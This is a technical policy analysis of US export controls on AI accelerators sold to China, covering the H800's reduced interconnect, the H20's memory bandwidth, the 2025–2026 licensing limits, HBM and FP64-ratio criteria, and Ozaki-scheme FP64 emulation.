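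DeepSeek overlapped most of the communication with computation. Its schedule, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so a chip can calculate for one batch while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip for moving data. It shortened the numbers sent to the experts to 8 bits and trained without tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links within a server.

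DeepSeek also changed the model itself, limiting the eight experts for each token to at most four servers, when they could have been in eight. A chip sends the token's data over the network once to each of these servers, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025), the company's later paper on hardware, attributes both this limit and the decision against tensor parallelism to the H800's reduced link speed.

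Nvidia slowed only the links inside a server, but a cluster of thousands of chips also relies heavily on the network between servers. Each of DeepSeek's H800s had its own network card for that traffic, with 50 GB per second in each direction, the same as in a standard H100 server. The links inside a server are nine times as fast as that on an H100 and four times as fast on an H800.

### What the slower links cost

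In May 2023 Reuters quoted industry experts who expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks, and thought it could double some costs. The table's example with 70 billion weights gives a similar range for time. If communication and computation don't overlap, the slower links make a step about 35 percent longer when the chips do arithmetic at full speed, and about 17 percent longer at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The H800 was still a large improvement on what Chinese buyers had. Tencent estimated that H800s would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to 4.

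DeepSeek's results suggest a loss at the low end of that range or below it. Zhao and colleagues put the cluster's useful work at 39 to 44 percent of the H800's 16-bit speed, depending on how they counted part of the calculation. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. The models and cluster sizes also differed, and DeepSeek has not published results for the same run on H100s.

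DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, about 15 percent, to handle communication, though a cluster of H100s would also have needed some blocks for this. The workaround also took engineering time. Writing such software is a real burden for a small team, but a company has to do it only once and can then use the software on every chip it owns.

### Why BIS dropped the criterion

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed interconnect bandwidth from 3A090. Its press release on the change, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted more directly that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. Gupta and colleagues argue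 that BIS had set the original threshold without properly considering which models developers could train on chips below it.

The A800 and H800 were already above the old throughput limit of 4,800, so removing the interconnect condition was enough to bring them under the controls. According to Export Compliance Daily, US officials said that the new performance density threshold would capture both chips, but the threshold wasn't needed for that.

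Removing the interconnect limit also brought in chips that had never had fast links. DIGITIMES lists the L40 and L40S data-centre cards and the RTX 4090 gaming card among the products affected. The L40S and RTX 4090 have a TPP above 4,800, and only their slow connections had kept them exempt under the first rule. The L40, with a TPP of only about 2,900, was covered because of the new, lower thresholds for data-centre chips. To spare gaming cards, BIS now relied on whether a maker designs or markets a chip for data centres. Interconnect still counts as evidence of that, since CSET gives a high-bandwidth connection socket as an example of a feature that marks a data-centre chip.

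BIS could have kept the criterion and lowered the threshold. A limit of 100 GB per second, for example, would have exempted the RTX 4090 (64 GB per second) and restricted the A800 (464 GB per second). Makers could still have built fast chips with slow links, but these would have been much worse for training than the H800. They would still have been useful for running models that fit on one chip, which an interconnect limit does little to prevent.

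The US government set a lower speed threshold for whole clusters that same month. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is 12.5 GB per second, a quarter of what each of DeepSeek's network cards could send. An operator who slowed a cluster's network to get below the threshold would have lost far more training speed than Nvidia's customers lost with the H800.

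### Chips that link only to a fixed set

A stricter approach keeps the links fast but limits which chips they can connect. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for such proposals and offered to exempt suitable products from 3A090. Its example is a product with up to 256 accelerators and their ordinary processors and network cards. These can exchange data with one another at full speed, but traffic between the set and the outside can't exceed 1 GB per second in at least one direction.

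Including connections to ordinary processors and network cards stops buyers from using them to get around the limit. An accelerator has to connect to a host processor to receive programs and data, and a buyer could use that connection to attach a fast network card, as DeepSeek did. Limiting speed in one direction is enough because chips that train a model together have to both send and receive data.

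For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the corrections at 16 bits come to about 1.3 TB. Sending them out of the set once at 1 GB per second would take 22 minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for one of DeepSeek's training steps, so two sets could hardly train such a model together in the usual way. Methods developed for training over the internet exchange corrections much less often, which would make this less of an obstacle.

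The main training run of DeepSeek-V3 would have taken about 14 months on a single set of 256 H800s at the same efficiency. The same number of Blackwell Ultra chips, which are two and a half times as fast at 8 bits, might do it in under six months. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computing power with each hardware generation unless the regulator also limits the total TPP of the set.

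The main advantage for buyers is that they get chips at full speed. Running a finished model sends little data outside the set of connected chips, since even a million tokens per second is only a few megabytes per second. Small and medium-sized training runs also work normally, and nobody has to inspect what the owner computes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, also suggests encrypting the connections between chips, which could improve security by letting the chips confirm which others belong to the set and by protecting the model's weights from theft.

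The engineering needed to limit which devices can communicate with each other is unfinished. BIS suggested that each device sign its messages with a secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the chip, so that others can reject messages from unrecognized devices. Ordinary software locks are much weaker. Nvidia's drivers used to block direct data transfers between RTX 4090 cards, but Gupta and colleagues report that the start-up Tiny Corp. published modified drivers in 2024 that allow them. A buyer can also open the devices and spend months trying to bypass the hardware protection.

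O'Gara and colleagues leave several design questions open, including how large a set of chips should be, how much outside bandwidth it should have, and whether the limits belong in the chips, the network switches or the management software. Limits in switches could hamper customers who use the same equipment for other work. An inspector would also need a way to confirm remotely that a set is intact.

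Repairs are a particular problem. If no chips can be added to a set, it shrinks each time one breaks, but an attacker could exploit a procedure for admitting replacements. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a set of 256 would have one about every eight days. Many interruptions need only a restart, but some chips would fail permanently over several years of use.

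*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks hardware-based enforcement among the least mature mechanisms it reviews. It estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take about 4 more years for enough chips to have the mechanism. BIS did not add an exemption for fixed sets of chips when it later changed the thresholds. Under the existing rules, grouping chips can even count against the maker, because exporters must add up the total processing performance of all the chips on a circuit board, according to CSET.

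Some proposals rely on incentives instead. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting certain countries receive more chips if the chips have a "High Security" certification from BIS. For consumer chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a small tax on features such as high-bandwidth networking in *Part III* of their series on hardware guarantees. Gaming cards already lack fast links, so their makers would pay nothing unless they added the links back.

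## Limits on memory bandwidth: the H20 and later chips

The October 2023 rule tightened the limits on arithmetic, dropped the limit on links between chips and set no limit on memory. Nvidia's next accelerator for China, the H20, has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, equally fast links and faster memory. It is poorly suited to training large models but outperforms the H100 at some kinds of text generation.

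### When memory limits text generation

For a single user, a division gives the highest possible speed:

Tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The model with 8 billion weights from the earlier example takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. An H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so it can generate at most 250 tokens per second, compared with 209 on an H100. For each token, the H20 takes 4 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle about 97 percent of the time.

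Serving many users at once makes better use of a chip's arithmetic units. The H20 can do about 37 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the H100 can do about 295. If a chip had to read only the model's weights, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at 37 users, and the H100 would overtake it at about 44.

In practice, the chip also reads each conversation's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Users share the weights but not this cache. In Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 1 GB. An H100 has room for 64 such caches beside the weights, and an H20, with 96 GB of memory, has room for 80.

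The table gives upper limits for this model, assuming that both chips run at their full theoretical speed:

| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One user, short conversation | 209 tokens per second | 250 tokens per second |
| As many 8,000-token conversations as fit in memory | 2,700 tokens per second | 3,300 tokens per second |
| 300 users, very short conversations | 62,000 tokens per second | 9,000 tokens per second |
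| Reading an 8,000-token prompt | 0.13 seconds | 0.86 seconds |

The H20 is slow at reading prompts because a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of weights. A company with both H100s and H20s could use the H100s to read prompts and the H20s to write answers.

### How the H20 fitted under the 2023 limits

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either speed gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. The die is 814 mm², so the performance density is about 2.9.

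The H20 is far below the two upper bands of 3A090 but close to the two lower ones. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold for one of them. The other starts at a density of 3.2, and the H20 is below that only because its die is so large. With the same TPP on a die of 740 mm² or less, it would have fallen under 3A090.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 989.5 | 148 | 15% |
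| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 3,350 | 4,000 | 119% |
| Links to other chips, GB per second | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The extra memory comes from one more stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100's package has room for six stacks but uses only five, and the H20 uses all six. Nvidia could also give the H20 the full 900 GB per second of link speed, more than twice the H800's, because BIS had just dropped the interconnect criterion.

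Intel planned the same kind of chip. *Intel's Gaudi 3 is coming to China* (Tom's Hardware) describes two versions of the Gaudi 3 accelerator for China that kept 128 GB of HBM and 3,700 GB per second of memory bandwidth but had a much lower power limit. TechNode (2024) reported that complying with the rules might require cutting AI performance by about 92 percent. The full Gaudi 3 has a TPP of about 29,400, so a 92 percent cut would leave about 2,350, almost the same as the H20's.

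### How good the H20 was in practice

The Institute for Progress describes the H20 as 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, a figure it credits to the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis published the figure in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, so it was a projection. The figure almost exactly matches the difference in memory bandwidth between the two chips, which suggests that it applies to work limited only by memory bandwidth.

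Measurements on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, suggest the opposite. In September 2025, engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group reported that a server with eight H20s generated about 5,700 tokens per second. In May, SGLang's developers had reported about 22,300 for a server with eight H100s running SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The two tests differed in prompt length and in how long users had to wait, so the ratio of almost four is only a rough guide. But the H20 would be expected to do badly here because DeepSeek's models compress the key-value cache heavily and do far more arithmetic for each byte of it that they read. An H20 can therefore reach its arithmetic limit before its bandwidth limit.

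Tencent used H20s for training too. Gupta and colleagues found H20s named in the published code of Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. They estimated the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, which is hard to reconcile with the H20 having 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress also notes that the instructions in Tencent's code cover only fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. It estimates that the full training run took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of full speed, 2,700 H20s would need over eight months to complete it, and the same number of H100s would need about 38 days.

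The Institute's main argument for restricting the H20 was that inference had become part of developing a model. Developers use inference to generate synthetic training text and to carry out reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and learns from the better attempts. Reasoning models also generate thousands of tokens before they answer. BIS had set its 2023 limits mainly with training in mind, so they did not cover a chip that was good at generating text.

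### The April 2025 licence requirement

The April 2025 requirement came in notices to companies, not in a published rule, so the public knows its terms only from those companies. NVIDIA said in a securities filing that the requirement covers any chip that matches the H20 in memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, but it gave no figures. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD's MI308 accelerator also came under restrictions.

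The figures came from Intel. TrendForce (2025), citing a Financial Times report, gives the limits that Intel described to its clients. A chip needed a licence if it reached any one of them:

- 1,400 GB per second of DRAM bandwidth, meaning bandwidth to its working memory
- 1,100 GB per second of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB per second for the two together

The combined limit prevents a designer from approaching the separate limits on memory bandwidth and link bandwidth in the same chip. For example, a chip with 1,399 GB per second of memory bandwidth can have only about 300 GB per second for its links.

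These figures don't match Nvidia's filing, which, read literally, would set the memory limit at the H20's own 4,000 GB per second. The H20's memory bandwidth is far above Intel's limit, but its links and expansion slot total 1,028 GB per second, slightly below the limit of 1,100. investingLive's summary of the same report, which puts the H20 far above Intel's limits, is therefore right only about memory. Nvidia's next designs suggest that it was working to the same limits as Intel.

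According to Nvidia's filing, the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. An older rule restricted exports for any Chinese machine with at least 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second) of 32-bit arithmetic in a space of 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that threshold. It used the chip's speed in TF32, a format that keeps only 19 bits of each number. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed, the figure would be about 4,500 chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million, far more than either figure.

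### Cards built to stay below 1,400

The RTX 5090D was Nvidia's top gaming card for China, with a TPP of about 4,750, just under the 4,800 limit for chips outside data centres. Its sixteen memory chips each supplied 112 GB per second, for a total of 1,792 GB per second. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced it with the RTX 5090D V2, which has the same arithmetic speed but only twelve memory chips, reducing its memory from 32 to 24 GB and its bandwidth to 1,344 GB per second. Twelve was the most Nvidia could keep, because a thirteenth would have raised the bandwidth to 1,456 GB per second, over the limit.

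The change suggests that Nvidia expected the April limits to apply to gaming cards too, although BIS had treated those cards more leniently since 2023. Chinese gamers got a card with a quarter less memory because of a limit aimed at text generation in data centres.

Nvidia built the RTX Pro 6000D for companies that wanted to run AI models. It uses GDDR, the usual memory for graphics cards, which sits on the circuit board rather than inside the processor's package. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the card's bandwidth was 1,398 GB per second, just under the limit of 1,400. The card sold badly. In September Reuters reported a price of about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) and quoted people who had found the card slower than a smuggled RTX 5090, which cost less than half as much.

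With the example model, the RTX Pro 6000D could generate at most 87 tokens per second for one user, about a third of the H20's maximum. Nvidia met the TPP limit with hardly any loss of text-generation speed, but it could not meet the bandwidth limit without losing most of that speed. For text generation, a limit on memory bandwidth is therefore harder to design around than the 2023 limits were.

Software can recover some of the lost speed. Storing the weights in 4 bits would let the RTX Pro 6000D generate up to about 350 tokens per second. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's weights from memory less often. Both methods also work on an H20, so it keeps its lead over the 6000D, but they let a buyer do more with any exempt chip.

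### Resumed sales and China's response

The US government reversed course in July 2025. Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the government assured Nvidia that H20 sales could resume, cleared AMD's MI308 and later announced a 15 percent fee on sales of both chips. Fortune describes the reversal as part of a trade truce with China.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, but its revenue under the new licences was only about $50 million, according to a summary of its November 2025 quarterly report by Game Industry Library (2025). By then China was discouraging purchases. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over possible security flaws in the H20, and in September, according to the Financial Times, told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. The poor sales therefore don't show that the chips had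 become useless to Chinese buyers.

### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. These limits are much looser than Intel's because they only determine how BIS reviews a licence application.

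| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth, GB per second | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| B200 with 42% less arithmetic | About 20,900 | 8,000 | No |
| Half a B200 | About 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |

The second-to-last row shows what the bandwidth limit adds. With a TPP limit alone, Nvidia could have repeated the H20 design with a newer chip, cutting its arithmetic performance and leaving its memory at full speed. The last row shows that a version of the B200 with only one of its two large dies would meet both limits. A separate condition excludes such a chip by requiring that the product was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

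BIS counts all the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is HBM inside the package or GDDR outside it. If the chip reaches some memory over a link, the maker can count that bandwidth as interconnect bandwidth instead, but can't leave it out of both totals.

The January definition of DRAM bandwidth does not count on-chip SRAM. The US company Groq built an inference chip with no DRAM, so its bandwidth under the definition is zero, although it reads its 230 MB of SRAM at about 80,000 GB per second. Using this gap is expensive, because the example model would need about 70 of these chips. Groq's chip also has a TPP of about 6,000, which is high enough for 3A090 to cover it anyway.

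### The position at the end of 2026

The new policy led to few deliveries at first. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but that shipments were still negligible. Shipments then rose for a time. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

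On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes a Georgetown University researcher who explains China's refusals by saying that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry.

Congress may now write Intel's figures into law. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill from April, would require a licence for chips that reach 1,400 GB per second of DRAM bandwidth, 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth or 1,700 combined. A 2025 proposal, the GAIN AI Act, also used 1,400 for memory, according to Tom's Hardware. On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill, but it is not yet law (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).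 Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Which civilian chips come near the limits

Most consumer products are far below all of these limits:

| Chip or product | Memory | Bandwidth, GB per second | Reaches 1,400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent high-end phone | Low-power DRAM | About 80 | No |
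| PlayStation 5 Pro | GDDR | 576 | No |
| Apple M3 Ultra, a desktop chip | Low-power DRAM | 819 | No |
| Nvidia L40S, a data-centre card | GDDR | 864 | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | GDDR | 1,008 | No |
| Nvidia A100, 40 GB version | HBM | 1,555 | Yes |
| AMD Venice, a server processor | Ordinary DRAM | 1,600 | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | GDDR | 1,792 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 3,350 | Yes |

A limit of 1,400 GB per second excludes phones, consoles and almost all PCs, but it covers the fastest gaming card and a general server processor. The AI OVERWATCH Act exempts both by leaving out central processing units and chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres. So despite its technical threshold, the bill still depends on intended market to spare civilian chips near the limit. The interconnect part could also cause trouble. A leading network switch chip moves over 6,000 GB per second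 in each direction, and whether the bill covers it might depend on whether lawyers consider it to have a "digital processing unit".

A higher limit would need fewer exemptions. A limit of 2,500 GB per second would exempt every consumer product in the table and restrict the H100, H20 and H200. It would also exempt the A100, even though that was the leading accelerator until 2022. The January limit of 6,500 GB per second does not separate civilian chips from accelerators, because even the H200 is below it.

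Any memory bandwidth limit low enough to cover the L40S would also cover gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which has more bandwidth. Yet the L40S has a TPP of about 5,800, over twice the H20's. A memory bandwidth limit works best in addition to a throughput limit, since each covers a kind of accelerator that the other misses.

### High-bandwidth memory as a marker

A regulator could restrict any chip that has HBM in its package instead of setting a bandwidth threshold. The Institute for Progress presents both as options, and would limit the HBM rule to chips that makers design or market for data centres. It considers the HBM rule simpler, because BIS has controlled HBM sold on its own since December 2024 and could reuse that definition, but less flexible, because a threshold is easier to update.

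BIS defines HBM as memory that supplies more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre it covers. A stack from the H100's generation supplies about 7, while a GDDR chip on an RTX 5090 supplies less than 1. That gap is much wider than the gap in total bandwidth between the RTX 5090 and the A100, and a designer can't bring HBM below the threshold by removing a memory chip or two. Inspectors could also look for HBM at the factory.

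The HBM test is the clearer of the two for today's consumer products, because no current phone, console or gaming card uses HBM. It would exempt the RTX 5090 regardless of the market the card is sold in. However, AMD sold gaming cards with HBM until 2019, and in 2018 Intel sold a laptop processor packaged with an AMD graphics chip and a stack of HBM. Both companies stopped mainly because of the cost, so consumer products could use HBM again if its price fell.

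Some equipment in data centres and telephone networks would need a separate exemption because it uses HBM. Broadcom's Jericho router chips use it to hold data waiting for a free line, and Intel's Xeon Max server processor uses it for scientific work. The test also checks only whether a chip has HBM, so a chip with one old stack counts the same as one with eight new ones.

The HBM test misses accelerators that use other memory. These include the L40S and the Rubin CPX, which Nvidia announced in September 2025 for reading long prompts. The Rubin CPX has 128 GB of GDDR because reading prompts depends more on arithmetic speed than on memory bandwidth. A TPP limit would cover both chips, but it would not cover the RTX Pro 6000D if Nvidia kept its TPP below 2,400, as it did with the H20. A buyer would need three RTX Pro 6000Ds to match the memory bandwidth of one H20.

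## 64-bit arithmetic as a mark of scientific chips

Scientific supercomputers need high-bandwidth memory and fast links as much as AI clusters do, so limits on those features restrict both. Their arithmetic differs more, because simulations often need 64-bit floating-point numbers (FP64), while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A regulator could therefore exempt any chip whose FP64 speed is high relative to its low-precision speed.

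The extra digits in FP64 limit the rounding errors that build up over a long simulation. Suppose a program moves a clock forward by 0.1 seconds ten million times, which should give 1,000,000 seconds. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is about 1,088,000, because a large total leaves too few digits to add 0.1 accurately. In FP64 the error is about 0.0002 seconds. Each step of a simulation starts from the previous result, so nothing removes the error. In AI training, each step compares the model's predictions with real text, so later steps can correct earlier rounding errors.

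### FP64 speed relative to 16-bit speed

Some accelerators have two FP64 speeds, one for ordinary units that can do any calculation and one for matrix units that speed up only matrix multiplication. The table divides each speed by the chip's dense 16-bit speed. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) lists the speeds of Nvidia's B200, B300 and Rubin. Most of the other figures come from the makers' specifications, including Nvidia's for the H100 and AMD's for the MI455X. The phone figures are estimates, as is the MI430X's 16-bit speed, which assumes the same ratios between formats as the MI455X.

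| Chip (speeds in trillion operations per second) | Ordinary FP64 | Matrix FP64 | Dense 16-bit | Ordinary FP64 ratio | Matrix FP64 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI430X, due in 2027 | 288 | Not published | About 1,150 | About 25% | Unknown |
| AMD MI325X | 81.7 | 163.4 | 1,307 | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 | 989.5 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 78.6 | About 2,500 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
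| Intel Xeon 8480+, a server processor | 3.6 | None | About 115 | 3.1% | None |
| Nvidia B200 | 37 | 37 | 2,250 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Recent high-end phone chip | About 0.2 | None | About 20 | About 1% | None |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | 200, in software | 4,000 | 0.8% | 5%, in software |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 1.3 | None | 330 | 0.4% | None |
| Nvidia H800 | 1 | 1 | 989.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
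| Nvidia B300 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2,250 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The older accelerators were good at both kinds of arithmetic, because Nvidia and AMD sold the same chips to laboratories and AI companies. A threshold of 5 percent on matrix FP64 would exempt the H100, the chip Meta used to train Llama 3. Even a threshold of 10 percent would exempt the MI325X, unless the regulator counted only ordinary FP64.

Newer AI chips have lost much of their FP64 speed. Del Sozzo et al. found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while FP64 speed grew more slowly. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) attributes the change to the spread of language models, which leads makers to use their limited silicon for low-precision matrix units. Nvidia cut FP64 speed by 97 percent between the B200 and the B300.

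AMD now makes separate chips for scientific computing and AI. TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* notes that the MI430X and MI455X share an architecture and have the same amount of memory. The MI430X has 58 times the FP64 speed of the MI455X but less than a quarter of its 4-bit speed. A threshold of 10 percent on ordinary FP64 would exempt the MI430X and restrict every other chip in the table.

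That would still exempt a powerful AI accelerator, because a chip with a high ratio can be good for both science and AI. AMD gives the MI430X's 4-bit speed as 9,200 trillion operations per second, which means a TPP of at least 36,800, more than twice the H100's. Its memory bandwidth is seven times the H100's. AMD sells the chip for AI and promises that simulation and AI training can share it "without compromise".

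Gaming cards fail the test because games hardly use FP64. Nvidia gave the RTX 4090 very little of it, and the card's ratio falls between those of two AI accelerators, Rubin and the MI455X. Exempting chips with a low ratio instead would also exempt the B300, another AI accelerator. Gaming cards would need some other exemption, as would phones and PCs.

The ratio varies among server processors. The Xeon's is only about 3 percent because Intel added matrix units for AI. A processor that does all its arithmetic in ordinary vector units can have a ratio of about 25 percent, because four 16-bit numbers fit in the space of one 64-bit number.

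Comparing FP64 speed with 16-bit speed also favours some of the newest AI chips. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its 16-bit speed understates its AI performance. A designer could deliberately slow a chip's 16-bit mode to raise the ratio of FP64 to 16-bit speed. Comparing FP64 speed with TPP instead would prevent this, because TPP uses whichever format gives the highest value.

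### The conflict with controls on weapons simulation

US policy treats fast FP64 as a reason to restrict a computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its 2022 rule partly by citing the computing needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It also cited its 2015 restrictions on four Chinese organisations over supercomputers that it believed had a role in nuclear explosive work. An older US measure for whole computers, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more.

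The 2022 restriction on exports for Chinese supercomputers has a 64-bit (FP64) threshold as well as a 32-bit one of 200 petaflops. Tom's Hardware gives the 64-bit threshold as 100 petaflops within the same volume of 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the supercomputer controls from China and Macau to all countries under a US arms embargo.

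An exemption for chips with high FP64 ratios would cover those that meet this definition in the smallest numbers. Reaching 100 petaflops of FP64 would take about 1,500 H100s, counting their matrix units, but only 348 MI430Xs. Such chips also score high on TPP, because its formula multiplies speed by bit length. The MI430X's FP64 speed alone gives it a TPP of 18,432. A scientific chip with no low-precision units would reach the 4,800 threshold at 75 trillion FP64 operations per second.

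The conflict matters less for an agreement that limits only AI, since weapons simulation would be outside its purpose. If an export control is meant to limit both AI and weapons simulation, exempting chips with a high FP64 ratio would exempt chips suited to weapons simulation.

### The H800's reduced FP64

The H100 can perform 34 trillion FP64 operations per second on its ordinary units and 67 trillion on its matrix units. Nvidia cut this to 1 trillion in the H800. It had left FP64 speed unchanged in the earlier A800, which Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists at 9.7 trillion on ordinary units and 19.5 trillion on matrix units, the same as the A100. Nvidia later reused the A800's chip in a workstation card. An Nvidia employee quoted in CRN's *Why Nvidia’s A800 Workstation GPU Uses A Chip Originally Made For China* said the main reason was its high FP64 speed.

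Nvidia seems never to have publicly explained the H800's cut in 64-bit arithmetic. In *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, a company spokesperson declined to say how the chip differed from the H100 and said only that it complied with the rules. Entry 3A090 didn't require the cut, since the H800's slower links were enough to exempt it.

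The supercomputer definition is a more likely reason for the FP64 cut. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 2 petaflops of FP64 and 137 petaflops of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, below both thresholds. The same number of H100s would have had 137 petaflops of FP64, over the limit. With the cut, a customer could install almost 3,000 chips in one room before reaching the 32-bit threshold, about twice as many as with H100s. These figures exclude the much faster TF32 format. If this was Nvidia's reason, the older policy pushed it to make a chip for China that was less useful for science but just as capable at AI arithmetic.

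### Computing FP64 results on 8-bit units

Software can now produce FP64 results on matrix units built for AI, using a method called the Ozaki scheme. Like long multiplication, its first version cuts each number into short slices, multiplies the slices on the fast matrix units and adds the products in the right positions. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, FP64 precision takes 11 slices per matrix, so multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other takes 121 matrix multiplications.

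The second version uses remainders and needs far fewer multiplications. To multiply 4 by 8, for example, a program could work only with remainders after division by 5 and by 7:

- Divided by 5, the numbers leave 4 and 3. Their product is 12, which leaves 2.
- Divided by 7, they leave 4 and 1. Their product is 4.
- The only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 7 is 32, the correct answer.

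For FP64, the software first scales the matrices and rounds their entries to whole numbers. It then divides the entries by each of at least 14 numbers, none above 256, and keeps the remainders, which fit the chip's 8-bit integer units. Each divisor requires one matrix multiplication, which the chip does without rounding errors. Nvidia has removed most of the integer units from the B300 and Rubin, so Uchino and colleagues adapted the method to 8-bit floating-point units, where it takes 36 multiplications.

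Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, tested this version on three accelerators. The table gives their results for square matrices with 16,384 rows and the speed-up for a much smaller size. The GB300 is a B300 paired with an Nvidia processor.

| Chip | 8-bit units used | FP64 units, trillion operations per second | Ozaki scheme, trillion operations per second | Speed-up, 16,384 rows | Speed-up, 1,024 rows |
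|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | Integer | 69 | 124 | 1.8× | 0.17× |
| Nvidia B200 | Integer | 36 | 131 | 3.6× | 0.29× |
| Nvidia GB300 | Floating-point | 1.1 | 64 | 58× | 4.4× |

The GB300 has almost no FP64 hardware, but with matrices of 32,768 rows it reached 74 trillion operations per second, more than the H100's theoretical 67 trillion. Small matrices gain less, or run slower, because preparing the numbers and reassembling the results takes up more of the time. On Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card, Uchino and colleagues measured speed-ups of 7 to 24 times with larger matrices. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) replaces the few remaining FP64 steps with integer arithmetic, so the method works on a chip with no FP64 units.

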